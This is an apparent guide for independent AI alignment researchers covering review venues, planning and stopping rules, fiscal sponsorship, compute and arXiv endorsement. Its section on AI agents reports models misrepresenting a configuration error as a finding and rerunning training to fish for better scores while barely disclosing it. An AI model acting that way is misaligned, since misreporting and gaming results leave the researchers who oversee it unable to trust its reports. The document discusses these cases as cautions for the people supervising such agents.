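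Defenders of forums say they are faster than formal venues and often franker. Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Conference reviewers are unpaid, and enough of them have given papers to ChatGPT that a leading machine learning conference has condemned the practice. Transformer credits both forums with detailed, good-faith discussion that traditional venues rarely match. Alignment researchers also accuse academics of being reluctant to criticise misleading work in public, while academics complain that alignment researchers neglect earlier literature. *Proceedings of ILIAD* considers both complaints partly justified.

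Some readers thought the criticism was several years out of date. One commenter replied to Transformer that most MATS fellows now publish at a main conference, but gave no figures. Another doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison, given how many kinds of organisation now do safety research.

Forum readers can point out a confused definition within a day, because any careful reader can see it. But an insular forum may have no reader who knows enough statistics to say that statisticians solved the problem decades ago. An independent researcher whose draft gets thirty approving comments on LessWrong should still send it to one specialist in the neighbouring field and ask what the problem is called there.

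### Journals, workshops and other reviewers

A journal's main advantage over a forum is that an editor has to find someone to read the paper closely. The Alignment Journal argues that deep expert review is rare on forums except for the most popular work. Its team has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its budget shows why free comments are so uneven. The team thinks it reasonable to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, nearly 6% of a $52,500 grant, and few strangers will do that much work unpaid.

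Paying reviewers hasn't yet guaranteed that there are enough of them. The Alignment Journal's website lists papers under review, and people can volunteer there to review them. In autumn 2026 it listed four papers that needed nine reviewers in total and had three. Kosoy is one of the journal's eight senior editors, so unusual mathematical work should at least reach somebody who can follow it. Authors may submit a preprint in any format.

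Other venues suit particular kinds of work. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) began accepting papers year-round in October, partly because its conference deadlines had forced it to assign some reviewers by availability rather than expertise. The Unjournal's *Research candidates for evaluation* invites suggestions of research in economics, social science and policy for paid public evaluation. Its scope includes AI governance but excludes most technical alignment work.

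Workshops offer conversation as well as review, but they can be expensive to attend, don't provide a formal publication and often filter poorly for quality. Some are aimed mainly at established people, such as the two-day *London Alignment Workshop* (2026), part of a series for leading machine learning researchers. Many conferences publish their reviews on OpenReview, a website where conferences and journals manage reviews, so a solo researcher can read what experts objected to in similar work before running an experiment. However, OpenReview doesn't find reviewers for an author who just uploads a paper.

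| Where the work goes | Who reads it | Time to a response | Main drawback for a solo researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Whoever is interested | Hours or days, if anyone replies | No duty to reply |
| Alignment Forum | Established alignment researchers | Three days for a decision | A rejection may come with one sentence |
| arXiv, a preprint server | Anyone who finds the paper | No organised response | No peer review, and new authors may need an endorsement |
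| Workshop | Reviewers and participants | Depends on the event's dates | Travel costs and uneven standards |
| Machine learning conference | Assigned reviewers | Three months or more | Tends to favour short-term results |
| Alignment Journal | Paid specialists | Four weeks per review is the aim | Reviewers may take time to find |

For a six-month project, formal review comes too late to correct early mistakes. If the grantee studying flattery submits a paper in week 20 and reviewers take four weeks, the first reviews arrive in week 24, ten weeks after the second date for deciding whether to stop. The grantee could publish a short forum post in week 5 with the first graph and a link to the questions, which would give readers a few days to spot the problem with question length before the first stopping date in week 6.

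## How solo researchers plan, check and stop their own work

Even a grantee with an advisor, a peer group and a few attentive readers makes most decisions alone, including which experiment to run next and whether the last one settled anything. Experienced researchers recommend written procedures for these decisions, each replacing a question a supervisor would have asked.

| A supervisor's question | What a solo researcher can do instead | What supports it |
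|---|---|---|
| Why this problem? | Answer the Hamming questions and write a short plan | Personal accounts |
| What should you do next? | Start with the step that has the highest chance of failure per day | A proof, if the estimates are roughly right |
| What did you expect to happen? | Keep a log of predictions and results | Trials of progress monitoring, mostly about health |
| Shouldn't you stop? | Set conditions for stopping in advance | Personal accounts |
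| What will you have to show for it? | Promise to publish whatever happens | Personal accounts |

### Choosing a problem and explaining why it matters

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, ate lunch for a while with the chemists there. He asked them what the important problems in their field were, and about a week later he asked which important problems they were working on. Finally he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't important and wouldn't lead to anything important, and they stopped welcoming him. People often quote only the first question, but *Research Hamming Questions* includes the two follow-ups, which are more uncomfortable to answer.

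In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth asks researchers what the most important problems in alignment are and how they are going to solve them. He thinks newcomers' most common mistake is having no idea what is holding the field back or how their project would help. He guessed that most people who had clear answers to both questions got grants, but at the time the Long-Term Future Fund was complaining that it had too few good projects to fund.

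The only evidence that the questions improve anyone's research is one anecdote. Hamming recalled that a chemist from that table thought about the question all summer and found it well worthwhile. The chemist soon became head of his group and later joined the National Academy of Engineering, while Hamming never heard of the others again. But the chemist hadn't changed his research, so his interest in the question may only have been a sign that he was already more thoughtful and ambitious than the others.

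Choosing the biggest problem can also be a mistake. Hamming didn't count time travel or antigravity as important problems, because nobody had a reasonable way to attack them. Someone with a six-month grant should be able to name something they could start in the first week. Steven Byrnes, who blogged for a year before applying for a grant, reassured Wentworth's readers that they didn't have to think of themselves as aiming for a major contribution.

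Wentworth also recommends using knowledge that other alignment researchers lack. He draws on systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics. An idea that needs only programming, some machine learning and the usual blogs has probably occurred to someone else already. By this standard, rmoehn's background in type systems was an advantage he gave up.

*Some advice on independent research* recommends writing two or three pages before starting a project, covering its goal, its steps, its relation to existing work and its theory of change, meaning the chain of events by which a result would do some good. For the grantee who wants to predict flattery from a model's internal activity, the predictor would first have to work on new questions, and then on newer models. A developer would then have to run it while people use the chatbot, and it would have to catch flattering answers with less compute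 than a second model would need to read them. This last condition looks the least likely to hold, and the grantee can ask someone at an AI company about it before writing any code.

Hobbhahn suggests asking a senior researcher only whether the project is worthwhile and realistic for someone working independently, because busy people won't comment in detail. A grantee who sends the plan too early may get back only criticisms they could have made themselves, while one who waits too long may already have wasted weeks.

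The plan should also record the researcher's real reason for choosing the project. Even an embarrassing reason, such as "I already had the code", is useful to see before the work begins. Wentworth points out that arguments someone invents after choosing a strategy don't make the strategy any better.

### Doing the most informative step first

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, used to do the easy parts of a project first. When he reached the hard part, he would hit a fundamental obstacle and have to throw away most of the earlier work. In *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), he recommends starting with whatever gives the most information per unit of time.

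Suppose the flattery project has two steps and fails unless both succeed. Step A is to build a large, carefully labelled set of questions. It takes 10 days and has a 90% chance of success. Step B is to check, on a few hundred existing questions, whether the model's internal activity predicts flattery better than question length does. It takes 2 days and has a 50% chance of success.

If the grantee does A first, they spend 10 days on it and have a 90% chance of going on to B, which takes 2 more. The expected time is 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 days. If they do B first, the expected time is 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 days. The project has a 45% chance of success in either order, but doing B first saves almost five days on average because the grantee often finds out sooner that the project won't work.

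The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let A take *a* days and succeed with probability *p*, and let B take *b* days and succeed with probability *q*. The expected costs are:

A first: a + pb

B first: b + qa

A should come first when a + pb is less than b + qa. Rearranging gives a(1 − q) < b(1 − p), and dividing both sides by ab gives:

(1 − p)/a > (1 − q)/b

Dividing a step's chance of failure by the days it takes gives 1% per day for step A and 25% per day for step B. The step with the higher figure should go first, so step B comes before step A.

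The rule works for any number of steps. Swapping two neighbouring steps doesn't change the expected cost of anything before or after them, so a researcher can keep swapping neighbours until the list runs from the highest figure to the lowest. This avoids comparing every possible order, which Steinhardt thought the calculation would require for more than two steps.

He preferred a variant that assumes a failure can appear at any moment during a step, instead of only at the end. It ranks steps by −ln(p)/t, where p is the chance of success and t is the time the step takes. The two versions can disagree in close cases, such as his example of a 30-minute task that succeeds 90% of the time and a four-hour task that succeeds 40% of the time. The short task should go first if failures appear only at the end, and the long one, by a small margin, if they can appear at any time.

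Nobody knows these probabilities precisely. Steinhardt calls his own numbers made up and sorts tasks into rough groups. But the rule can still work when the estimates are far off. If step B's chance of failure were 10% instead of 50%, its failure rate would be 5% a day, still five times step A's.

It is often best to start with a quick test of a time-consuming step. Before spending 10 days on the dataset, the grantee could label 50 questions by hand to see whether two people agree on what counts as flattery. Steinhardt also recommends temporarily cheating on a difficult component to see how well the whole system could possibly work. If the predictor does badly even with perfect labels, a better labelling method won't help.

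The proof applies only when the researcher can do the steps in any order, the steps' chances of success are independent, and a half-finished project is worth nothing. A dataset that other people could use has value even if the rest of the project fails, so it might be worth building first. Steinhardt's evidence that the approach improves research is his own experience. He made little progress for over a year, then finished a project every four months on average after adopting it, though he says other changes contributed too.

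*Exploit or Explore?* examined structural biology laboratories, which work out the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, using daily records of more than 300,000 projects. In its simulations, the laboratories would have produced substantially less, with fewer citations, if they hadn't tried some projects partly to learn from them. This gives some support for spending time on gathering information, but the laboratories could tell clearly whether they had found a structure and had thousands of other molecules to switch to, advantages that independent researchers seldom have.

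### Writing down predictions and stopping conditions

Researchers who log their predictions can later check what they believed before they knew the answer. Memory is less reliable, as rmoehn's changing explanations of his four years suggest. In this invented log for the flattery project, the grantee decides in week 1 to stop in week 6 if the predictor hasn't reached 70% accuracy on 300 questions matched for length. Half the model's replies are flattering, so guessing would score 50%.

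| Week | Prediction | Confidence | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The predictor will beat question length by 5 points | 70% | Predictor 90%, length 88% | Match the questions for length |
| 3 | It will stay above 75% on matched questions | 60% | 58% | Find out why before trying another version |
| 4 | Wrong labels explain the drop | 50% | Only 6 of 300 labels were wrong | Look for another cause |
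| 6 | A larger model will give at least 70% | 40% | 59% | Stop and publish |

The difference between 58% and 59% is well within chance, but without the week 1 entry it might look like progress. A measured accuracy near 60% is typically off by about 3 percentage points on 300 questions and about 9 on 30. The stopping condition needs to include how much data the test will use, because an unlucky result on a small sample could otherwise end a good project.

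The grantee can also use the log to check whether their confidence matches their results. If someone makes 20 separate predictions at 70% confidence and that confidence is accurate, they should be right about 14 times, and would get 8 or fewer right only about once in 200 such sets. A researcher who does get 8 or fewer right should lower their estimates before using them to decide which step comes first.

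Steinhardt recommends splitting work into tasks of 20 minutes to 2 hours, estimating how long each will take and recording how long it took. When he is in practice, his estimates are off by about 30% on average, and he thinks people can improve within weeks. The trials that Harkin and colleagues combined give only modest support for keeping a private log. The main argument for logging scientific predictions is that people otherwise forget what they expected.

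Stopping conditions should distinguish a single attempt from the whole approach. Steinhardt warns that a failed experiment may rule out only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an idea, so he asks why it failed. He once spent months on different approaches to a problem before realising that they all failed for the same reason, which he had enough data to see after a couple of weeks. A grantee could set a rule to drop an approach once three attempts have failed for the same reason and they can't think of a version that would avoid it.

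Discouragement alone isn't enough to justify stopping a project. When Steinhardt feels pessimistic about an idea, he tries to show that it can't work, and he often feels more optimistic if he fails. The same test might have shown rmoehn that some of the projects he dropped deserved more time.

A researcher working alone can always rewrite a stopping condition when its date arrives. Sending the condition to an advisor or peer group in week 1 makes it harder to change unnoticed, and explaining a change to them would at least require a reason.

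### Promising to publish, and when that misleads

Hobbhahn recommends "product-driven research", in which the researcher plans from the start to publish a post answering the research question, even if all they can report is that they tried several things and nothing worked. A grantee who stops the flattery project in week 6 would then still have a write-up to show the funder, which makes stopping easier.

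Steinhardt is less keen than most people on publishing negative results, unless the researcher understands what caused the failure. Reporting only that an attempt to predict flattery failed would save other people little time, because they might succeed with a different method. Explaining that the predictor was detecting question length, and including the matched questions, would let them avoid the same mistake. Reviewers can value this kind of result. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports that a human reviewer credited a largely negative paper with identifying "a clear and reproducible failure mode".

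Promising a finished product by a deadline works better for experiments than for the hardest conceptual questions. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, by tsvibt, doesn't discuss publication deadlines, but its advice implies an objection to them. Important problems tend to be hard to explain to funders and collaborators, and researchers may secretly want an idea to be good because it would attract both. Someone who promises a finished post in eight weeks will probably choose a question they can answer in eight weeks. If they set out to understand what values are, they may instead publish a tidy result about something simpler and spend the next year extending it.

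tsvibt wants conceptual researchers to check their ideas constantly. He advises beginners to look for flaws in complete proposals for safe AI instead of single components. Otherwise they won't learn to spot "shell games", in which a proposal seems to work because the difficulty is always in a component nobody is examining. When a proposal fails, he wants the researcher to draw a sweeping conclusion, such as that no proposal can work without a certain feature, and then try to refute it. This is compatible with Steinhardt's warning about reading too much into one failure, because tsvibt treats the conclusion as a new guess to test.

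A conceptual researcher could commit to a publishing schedule without promising results. Each month, they might publish the proposals they tried to break, why each one failed, and the assumption they now doubt most. tsvibt also suggests doing some work that is easier for others to understand, which would help a grantee who needs a renewal. Hobbhahn's advice draws on about a year of independent research, and tsvibt's on about a decade of attempts at the hard problem. tsvibt says that their own advice comes without evidence.

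### What AI agents change for someone working alone

In 2026 a solo researcher can hand much of the execution to AI agents, which can work for days with little help, writing code, running experiments and drafting a paper. In the best test of this, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing time. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

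The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, though 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers, which may have made them harsher. Still, their objections were specific. For example, a reviewer called it "a huge leap" for one agent to try a few signals inside a model, find that they didn't work, and conclude that no such signal would.

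Both agents started with reasonable ideas and gave up the most ambitious within ten hours, after tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. A person who follows Steinhardt's ordering rule could make the same mistake, because a quick test saves time only if it can distinguish bad ideas from good ones.

AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that human experts later raised, and the agents' built-in reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than changing the research. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the built-in reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected anything.

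More capable models are still unreliable judges of their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two models that top its index of AI capabilities. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. In a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, greater capability didn't reduce this bias and could make it worse (reported in Tech Times, *When AI Grades AI*, 2026).

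An earlier round of Epoch's tests produced an error much like the flattery grantee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grantee who read only the summary would have believed this finding, but opening a few of the empty answers would have revealed the problem.

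Agents can also make random variation look like progress. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models hadn't seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the original technique's gain, after adjusting for training speed. Both agents reran nearly identical training, which made them more likely to get a good score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

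If the score of a useless method typically varies by one percentage point between runs, the best of 10 runs will score about 1.5 points too high on average. The grantee should therefore have every run recorded automatically, and test the winner once on questions the agent has never had access to.

AI agents do much better when a benchmark defines success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents develop training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results. A grantee trying to lower a score on an established test may therefore add little by suggesting methods, and could instead spend the time checking whether the test measures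 the right thing.

The order of steps also matters less when execution is fast. Suppose an agent builds the flattery dataset in one day instead of 10, with the same 90% chance of success. Doing the dataset first then takes 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 days on average, and doing the two-day check first takes 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. Starting with the check saves 0.3 days, compared with nearly five when the dataset took 10 days. But if the grantee needs two days to inspect the agent's dataset, the step takes three days and the saving rises to 1.3 days.

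The grantee should personally make the decisions that the agents handled badly. Before a run, the grantee writes down the question, the comparison with question length and the stopping condition. After the run, the grantee can put the draft through eggsyntax's blind check, using a model from a different company. Kirgis and colleagues found that the AI reviews mixed fatal flaws with minor ones, so the grantee should ask which single flaw would make the conclusion false and check that one personally. If the same flaw appears in two reviews in a row and the agent has only added a caveat, the grantee should redesign the experiment or stop.

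Reading AI agents' output may become the main limit on how much a solo researcher can delegate to them. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a set of case studies from Arcadia Impact, people supervising agents often misjudged how the work had gone. There was too much to read, and the agents' descriptions became harder to understand as the runs went on. A grantee who works alone has nobody to share the reading with, so running one experiment they can inspect fully is more useful than running ten they know only from the agent's summary.

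## Legal, financial and technical support for people without an institution

Universities and companies have staff who pay researchers, insure them, sign contracts and buy software. Independent researchers have to do this work themselves or find someone else to do it. A fiscal sponsor, a charity that administers a grant on a researcher's behalf, can take over some of this work. The table compares a grant paid directly to a researcher with one paid to a sponsor that employs the researcher.

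| Task | Grant paid directly | Sponsor employs the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll and tax | Researcher saves for tax and files as self-employed | Sponsor deducts tax from each salary payment |
| Health insurance | Researcher buys it | Sponsor may offer a plan, paid for from the grant |
| Working abroad | Researcher needs a visa that allows self-employment | Sponsor may be able to support a work visa |
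| Contracts and liability | In the researcher's name | Mostly in the sponsor's name |
| Ethics review | Researcher finds a review board | Usually the same |
| Computing and AI models | Researcher pays or applies for credits | Same, though the sponsor can pay the bills |
| Journals | Free copies, or a request to the author | Usually the same |
| Affiliation on papers | "Independent researcher" | Sponsor's name, if it agrees |

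Ethics review is easy to forget. If the grantee with the flattery project wanted to test how flattery affects real users, a journal might refuse to publish the study unless an ethics board had approved it beforehand. Universities have these boards for their own staff, but an outsider may have to pay a commercial board or find a university partner.

### How fiscal sponsorship works

Some donors can't or won't pay individuals. Ashgro's *FAQs* explain that private foundations and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which donors recommend gifts) often give only to American public charities. Ashgro is one of these charities and hosts AI safety projects, including those of individual researchers who have won a grant, because setting up a new charity is rarely worthwhile for a small or temporary project.

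Suppose a foundation of this kind offers the flattery grantee $60,000 for a year. The grantee signs an agreement with a sponsor. The foundation then signs the grant contract with the sponsor and sends it the money. The sponsor takes its fee, hires the grantee and files the tax returns. It uses the rest of the money to pay the grantee's salary and approved expenses, such as computing time.

Lawyers call this arrangement Model A. The project has no separate legal existence, so the sponsor ultimately controls its assets and debts, as *How to accelerate your new EA organization* explains. Under the terms of Superbloom (2026), a design charity that hosts other projects, Superbloom accepts full legal liability for what a project does and owns any intellectual property the project creates unless the two agree otherwise in writing. A grantee who plans to release code should therefore get the sponsor's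 written permission before starting work.

In the looser Model C, the charity accepts the donor's money and grants it to a person or organisation that remains legally separate. Film Independent's *Fiscal Sponsorship FAQ* says film-makers keep ownership of their projects and are responsible for tax reporting and liability. The Raft Foundation, which offers both models, warns that Model C grants are generally taxable income, although recipients can often deduct their costs. A researcher under Model C pays a fee and still does most of the paperwork, so the main benefit is access to donors who give only to charities.

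Sponsors also differ in how closely they oversee a project, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025). A charity that is liable for everyone it hosts has good reason to be cautious. After FTX collapsed, the charity hosting Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, made the group stop a pledge drive. Giving What We Can's director, Luke Freeman, said the board had set a conservative rule and had no time to consider exceptions.

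Paying a researcher directly leaves more of the legal work to the funder, which must be able to show that the money served a charitable purpose. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's head said that he was worried about legal risk and that many of the legally complex grants, such as those to individuals, took a disproportionate amount of time. He understood that EA Funds was improving its procedures so that the replacement fund could make such grants more easily.

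### What a researcher keeps from $60,000

The cost of a sponsor is easiest to see in take-home pay. For a single grantee who lives in a US state with no income tax and has no other income or deductible expenses, the first $16,100 of income in 2026 is free of federal income tax. The next $12,400 is taxed at 10%, and the rest, at this level of income, is taxed at 12%.

An employer and employee each pay half of the 15.3% payroll tax that funds Social Security and Medicare, while a self-employed person pays all of it, on 92.35% of profit. On a $60,000 direct grant treated as self-employment income, that is 60,000 × 0.9235 × 0.153, or about $8,480. The grantee can deduct half of this from taxable income, and then owes about $4,510 in income tax.

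If a sponsor charges 10%, it has $54,000 left to cover the salary and the employer's half of the payroll tax. The salary is 54,000 ÷ 1.0765, or about $50,160. Ashgro typically charges 5 to 10%, depending on the project's size and complexity, so the table shows both ends of that range.

| | Direct grant | Sponsor charging 5% | Sponsor charging 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's fee | $0 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
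| Payroll taxes, both halves | $8,500 | $8,100 | $7,700 |
| Income tax | $4,500 | $4,200 | $3,800 |
| Left for the researcher | $47,000 | $44,700 | $42,500 |

Having a sponsor therefore reduces the grantee's take-home pay by $2,300 to $4,500. The reduction is smaller than the fee because the grantee pays less tax on a lower salary.

Tax details could change the comparison. A self-employed grantee may qualify for a business deduction worth about another $950. If the grant counts as a fellowship that doesn't pay for services, the grantee may owe no self-employment tax and would keep about $55,000. That difference is larger than any sponsor's fee, so it is worth asking an accountant about the wording of the grant agreement before signing.

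If a sponsor provides health insurance costing $6,000 a year, neither the sponsor nor the grantee pays payroll tax on that part of the grant, which saves about $800 compared with buying the same cover while self-employed. But a sponsor with only a few employees may not offer a plan, so the grantee should ask.

### Who hosts alignment researchers in 2026

AI Safety Support, an Australian charity, once offered newcomers free health coaching, a newsletter and someone to talk to, as well as fiscal sponsorship. In *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, JJ Hepburn, who ran it, announced an indefinite pause. He was burnt out, and the organisation had run out of money while waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) to decide on its application. A few days later he learned that the LTFF was itself short of funds. One donor who could have funded the charity for a year had hesitated, taking the LTFF's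 silence as a sign of hidden doubts.

The charity continued to host several other projects, and Hepburn moved to Ashgro. Ashgro handles accounting, expenses and personnel matters, and the researchers it sponsors can live in most countries. *Founder Toolkit* (2026), a directory for people starting AI safety projects, still listed Ashgro as a sponsor in March 2026. The directory also lists the AI Alignment Foundation, which sponsors independent researchers and makes grants to them, and Beacon, a new sponsor that promises researchers "bureaucracy shielding".

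BERI, a Berkeley charity, also offers sponsorship, mainly to research groups and especially those at universities. It used to sponsor MATS, which is now an independent charity, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*. BERI is therefore a better fit for a team that may grow than for one person with a year's funding.

A $60,000 grant is too small for some hosts. In *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, Convergence Analysis requires a project to spend at least $100,000 a year. It offers to receive grants, pay staff and do the bookkeeping for about 7% of spending, and promises a decision within two weeks of an introductory call. Lightcone Commons, whose usual platform fee is 3%, can act as the sponsor itself, so someone funded through it may not need a separate host.

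Low fees can make sponsors fragile. *As fiscal hosting expands, what philanthropy should know*, published by CEP, a research group that studies charitable giving, argues that sponsors take on large legal and financial responsibilities for modest fees. A sponsor that charges 10% earns $6,000 from the example grant, even if it has to deal with a contract dispute that year. The grantee should ask what would happen to the remaining money if the sponsor closed.

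### The incubator that would have employed independents

In 2023 Alexandra Bos looked for a co-founder for a new organisation, Catalyze Impact, that would combine administration with some of a supervisor's functions. She argued that independent research demanded fundraising and self-management skills that had little to do with being good at research. Bos proposed to help researchers raise money, match them with mentors and peers, and coach them. Catalyze would also hire researchers who already had funding as "employees", so that they would have less paperwork and an affiliation to put on their work.

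One independent researcher asked what obligations would come with being an employee. Bos replied that the arrangement shouldn't restrict the research at all. She probably meant this, but under Model A the sponsor has legal control even if it doesn't intend to use it. In the LessWrong discussion of the same proposal, *Co-found an incubator for independent AI safety researchers*, another commenter asked how matching people with mentors would help when mentors were the main shortage.

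Catalyze received $30,000 from the funder Lightspeed in August 2023, then dropped its plan to employ independent researchers. Its *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program* instead proposed to help founders start research organisations that could employ people. The team had compared dozens of ways to support the field and concluded that a shortage of jobs was pushing talented people into independent work, which it described as a poor option for anyone with "a mortgage and family".

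Catalyze asked for $635,000 and had raised about $130,000 by 2024, enough for a reduced version. The pilot ran from November 2024 to February 2025 and produced eleven organisations. Three of them raised a total of about $315,000 from Catalyze's circle of donors. Participants estimated the programme had saved them about 11 months on average, though they could not know how long they would have taken without it. One of the founders, Jacques Thibodeau, had previously been an independent alignment researcher.

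Catalyze still incubates organisations. Ashgro already provides the employment that Bos proposed for independents, but not the mentoring and coaching that were also in the plan. Those would have done the most to replace a supervisor, and they are harder to fund with a percentage of someone's grant.

### Computing power and access to models

Technical researchers also need computers and AI models. When Bos advertised her plan in 2023, one commenter thought many promising alignment projects required the most advanced models, and suggested that the incubator negotiate access with AI companies. Another replied that conceptual work and much of interpretability didn't need them, and that there were more questions about small models than time to answer them. The first commenter agreed that such projects existed, but doubted many would matter if very powerful AI was coming soon.

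An open-weight model may suit the flattery project better than the most capable model, because the grantee needs to see the model's internal activity. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and inspect that activity, whereas companies usually only let customers send text to a model and read its replies. The grantee can develop the predictor on a small open model and rent larger machines only for the final tests.

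Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning open-weight models. The company suggests testing whether safeguards survive later training and whether narrow training causes broad misbehaviour, but welcomes other safety projects that could use the credits. A researcher studying flattery, for example, might train a model to agree with users about films and check whether it starts agreeing with their mistakes about medicine.

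Credits don't cover living expenses, so a researcher with no other income would still need a grant. Credits can also distort the choice of project. Someone with $50,000 of training credits and three months left to use them may run more training because it is free, even when better questions would improve the experiment more.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also run schemes that give outside researchers credits to use their models. The credits reduce costs but do not necessarily let researchers see inside a model or use an unreleased one. They matter less to someone whose experiments are cheap. For example, Kirgis and colleagues allowed each of their AI agents $3,000 for model use, which is 5% of a $60,000 grant.

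Some companies give access or money through intermediaries. In March 2026 OpenAI gave MATS subscriptions to its chatbot and coding agent worth an estimated $120,000. If only the 120 fellows in the summer programme used them, that would be about $1,000 each. A researcher who leaves MATS to work alone may have to start paying for the same tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million from AI companies and charities for research independent of the companies. The fund's first administrator announced its own closure in June 2025, and the Forum has run the fund directly since then.

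### Getting a paper onto arXiv

Most machine learning researchers post papers on arXiv before or instead of publishing them in a journal. New authors need an endorsement for the subject they want to post in. Until January 2026, an email address from a recognised institution was generally enough. *arXiv cuts down on AI slop* (Jones, 2026) reports that since 21 January, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. The chair of arXiv's editorial council said the change was meant to discourage unskilled people from submitting rubbish, much of it written by AI.

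Most independent researchers already lacked an institutional address, so the new rule mainly removed an advantage that other newcomers had over them. It may still hurt them, because students who used to be let in automatically now compete for the same endorsers' attention. An email address from a fiscal sponsor won't solve the problem.

A co-authored paper may not be enough for automatic endorsement on arXiv. In mathematics, a researcher needs both an earlier paper and an institutional address, according to *Math Endorsement*. Researchers who don't qualify have to start a submission, wait for an email containing a link, and send that link to a suitable author. arXiv recommends someone who knows both the researcher and the subject. This is easy for a student who can ask a supervisor, or a grantee whose advisor posts regularly on arXiv.

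Researchers are less dependable when they don't know the person asking. One astronomer refuses every request because there are too many to sort through. The software researcher Martin Monperrus will consider people he doesn't know, but he first asks for a full draft and runs it through an automated AI review. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes asking arXiv for a provisional route in which its own staff would review the paper. The researcher disclosed a disability and requested an accommodation, and reports that arXiv replied, "we cannot make exceptions."

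Since October 2025, arXiv has also required computer science review articles and position papers to pass peer review at a journal or conference before it will consider them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). This can affect newcomers, who often begin by summarising existing work, and conceptual alignment researchers, who often write arguments instead of reporting experiments. The researcher who spent eight months summarising 70 interpretability papers would now need a journal or conference to accept the result before posting it on arXiv.

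arXiv now bans authors for a year if they submit AI output they evidently haven't checked, such as a table with a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, arXiv takes their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. Since nobody else will check the paper before it is submitted, a grantee whose agent drafts it should read every line.

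For a six-month project, the grantee should find an endorser in the first month rather than wait for a finished paper. If nobody agrees, the grantee can still post the work on a forum or a personal website, where other researchers can read it but may be less likely to find and cite it.

### How much administration affects the research

Some projects could not exist without administrative help. In Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, the coordinator of AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI risk, says Ashgro made the project possible by keeping bureaucracy away and working out how to pay a team in several countries. The quotation comes from the sponsor's own homepage, but the claim is plausible because paying people in several countries is much harder than paying one person in one country. Visas can matter just as much. One user of AI Safety Support had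 hoped it would eventually sponsor British work visas, and said its closure might affect their decision to move to Britain.

A lone grantee working in their own country probably has less to gain. If setting up takes two days and paperwork another half-day a month, they lose eight days a year, or about 3.5% of their working time. In the earlier calculation, frequent wrong turns wasted 21% of working time, even with a perfect review every four weeks. These figures are assumptions, but paperwork would have to take several times longer to waste as much time.

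rmoehn's four years in Kagoshima point the same way. A sponsor would have paid his salary on time and filed his taxes while he continued with the same mistaken plan. Under Model A, it would even have had the legal power to stop him, which an advisor lacks. But sponsors check whether money goes to a charitable purpose, and a mistaken research plan can pass that check for years.

In the $60,000 example, choosing a direct grant over a sponsor that charges 10% saves about $4,500. That would buy 30 hours with a paid advisor at the $150 an hour assumed earlier, or slightly more than an hour every other week for a year. A grantee whose funder will pay them directly, and who doesn't need a visa or employees, would probably get more from the advisor than from the sponsor.

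## What unaffiliated research in other fields shows

Sceptics of unsupervised alignment research sometimes argue that no other field has junior people working alone without clear structures. One reply is that Einstein did his best work that way, writing his 1905 papers on light, atoms and special relativity while he was a patent examiner in Bern. Defenders of the comparison add that such careers used to be more common, that a preparadigmatic field suits people working alone, and that a few founding discoveries could justify funding many people who find nothing.

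### Einstein's readers

When Einstein was working outside academia in 1905, he already had a physics diploma from the polytechnic in Zurich, with an overall grade of 5 out of 6, and had published regularly in a leading physics journal. *On Einstein's Doctoral Thesis* (Straumann, 2005) singles out three of Einstein's earlier papers as crucial to what followed. They were on statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the motion of atoms.

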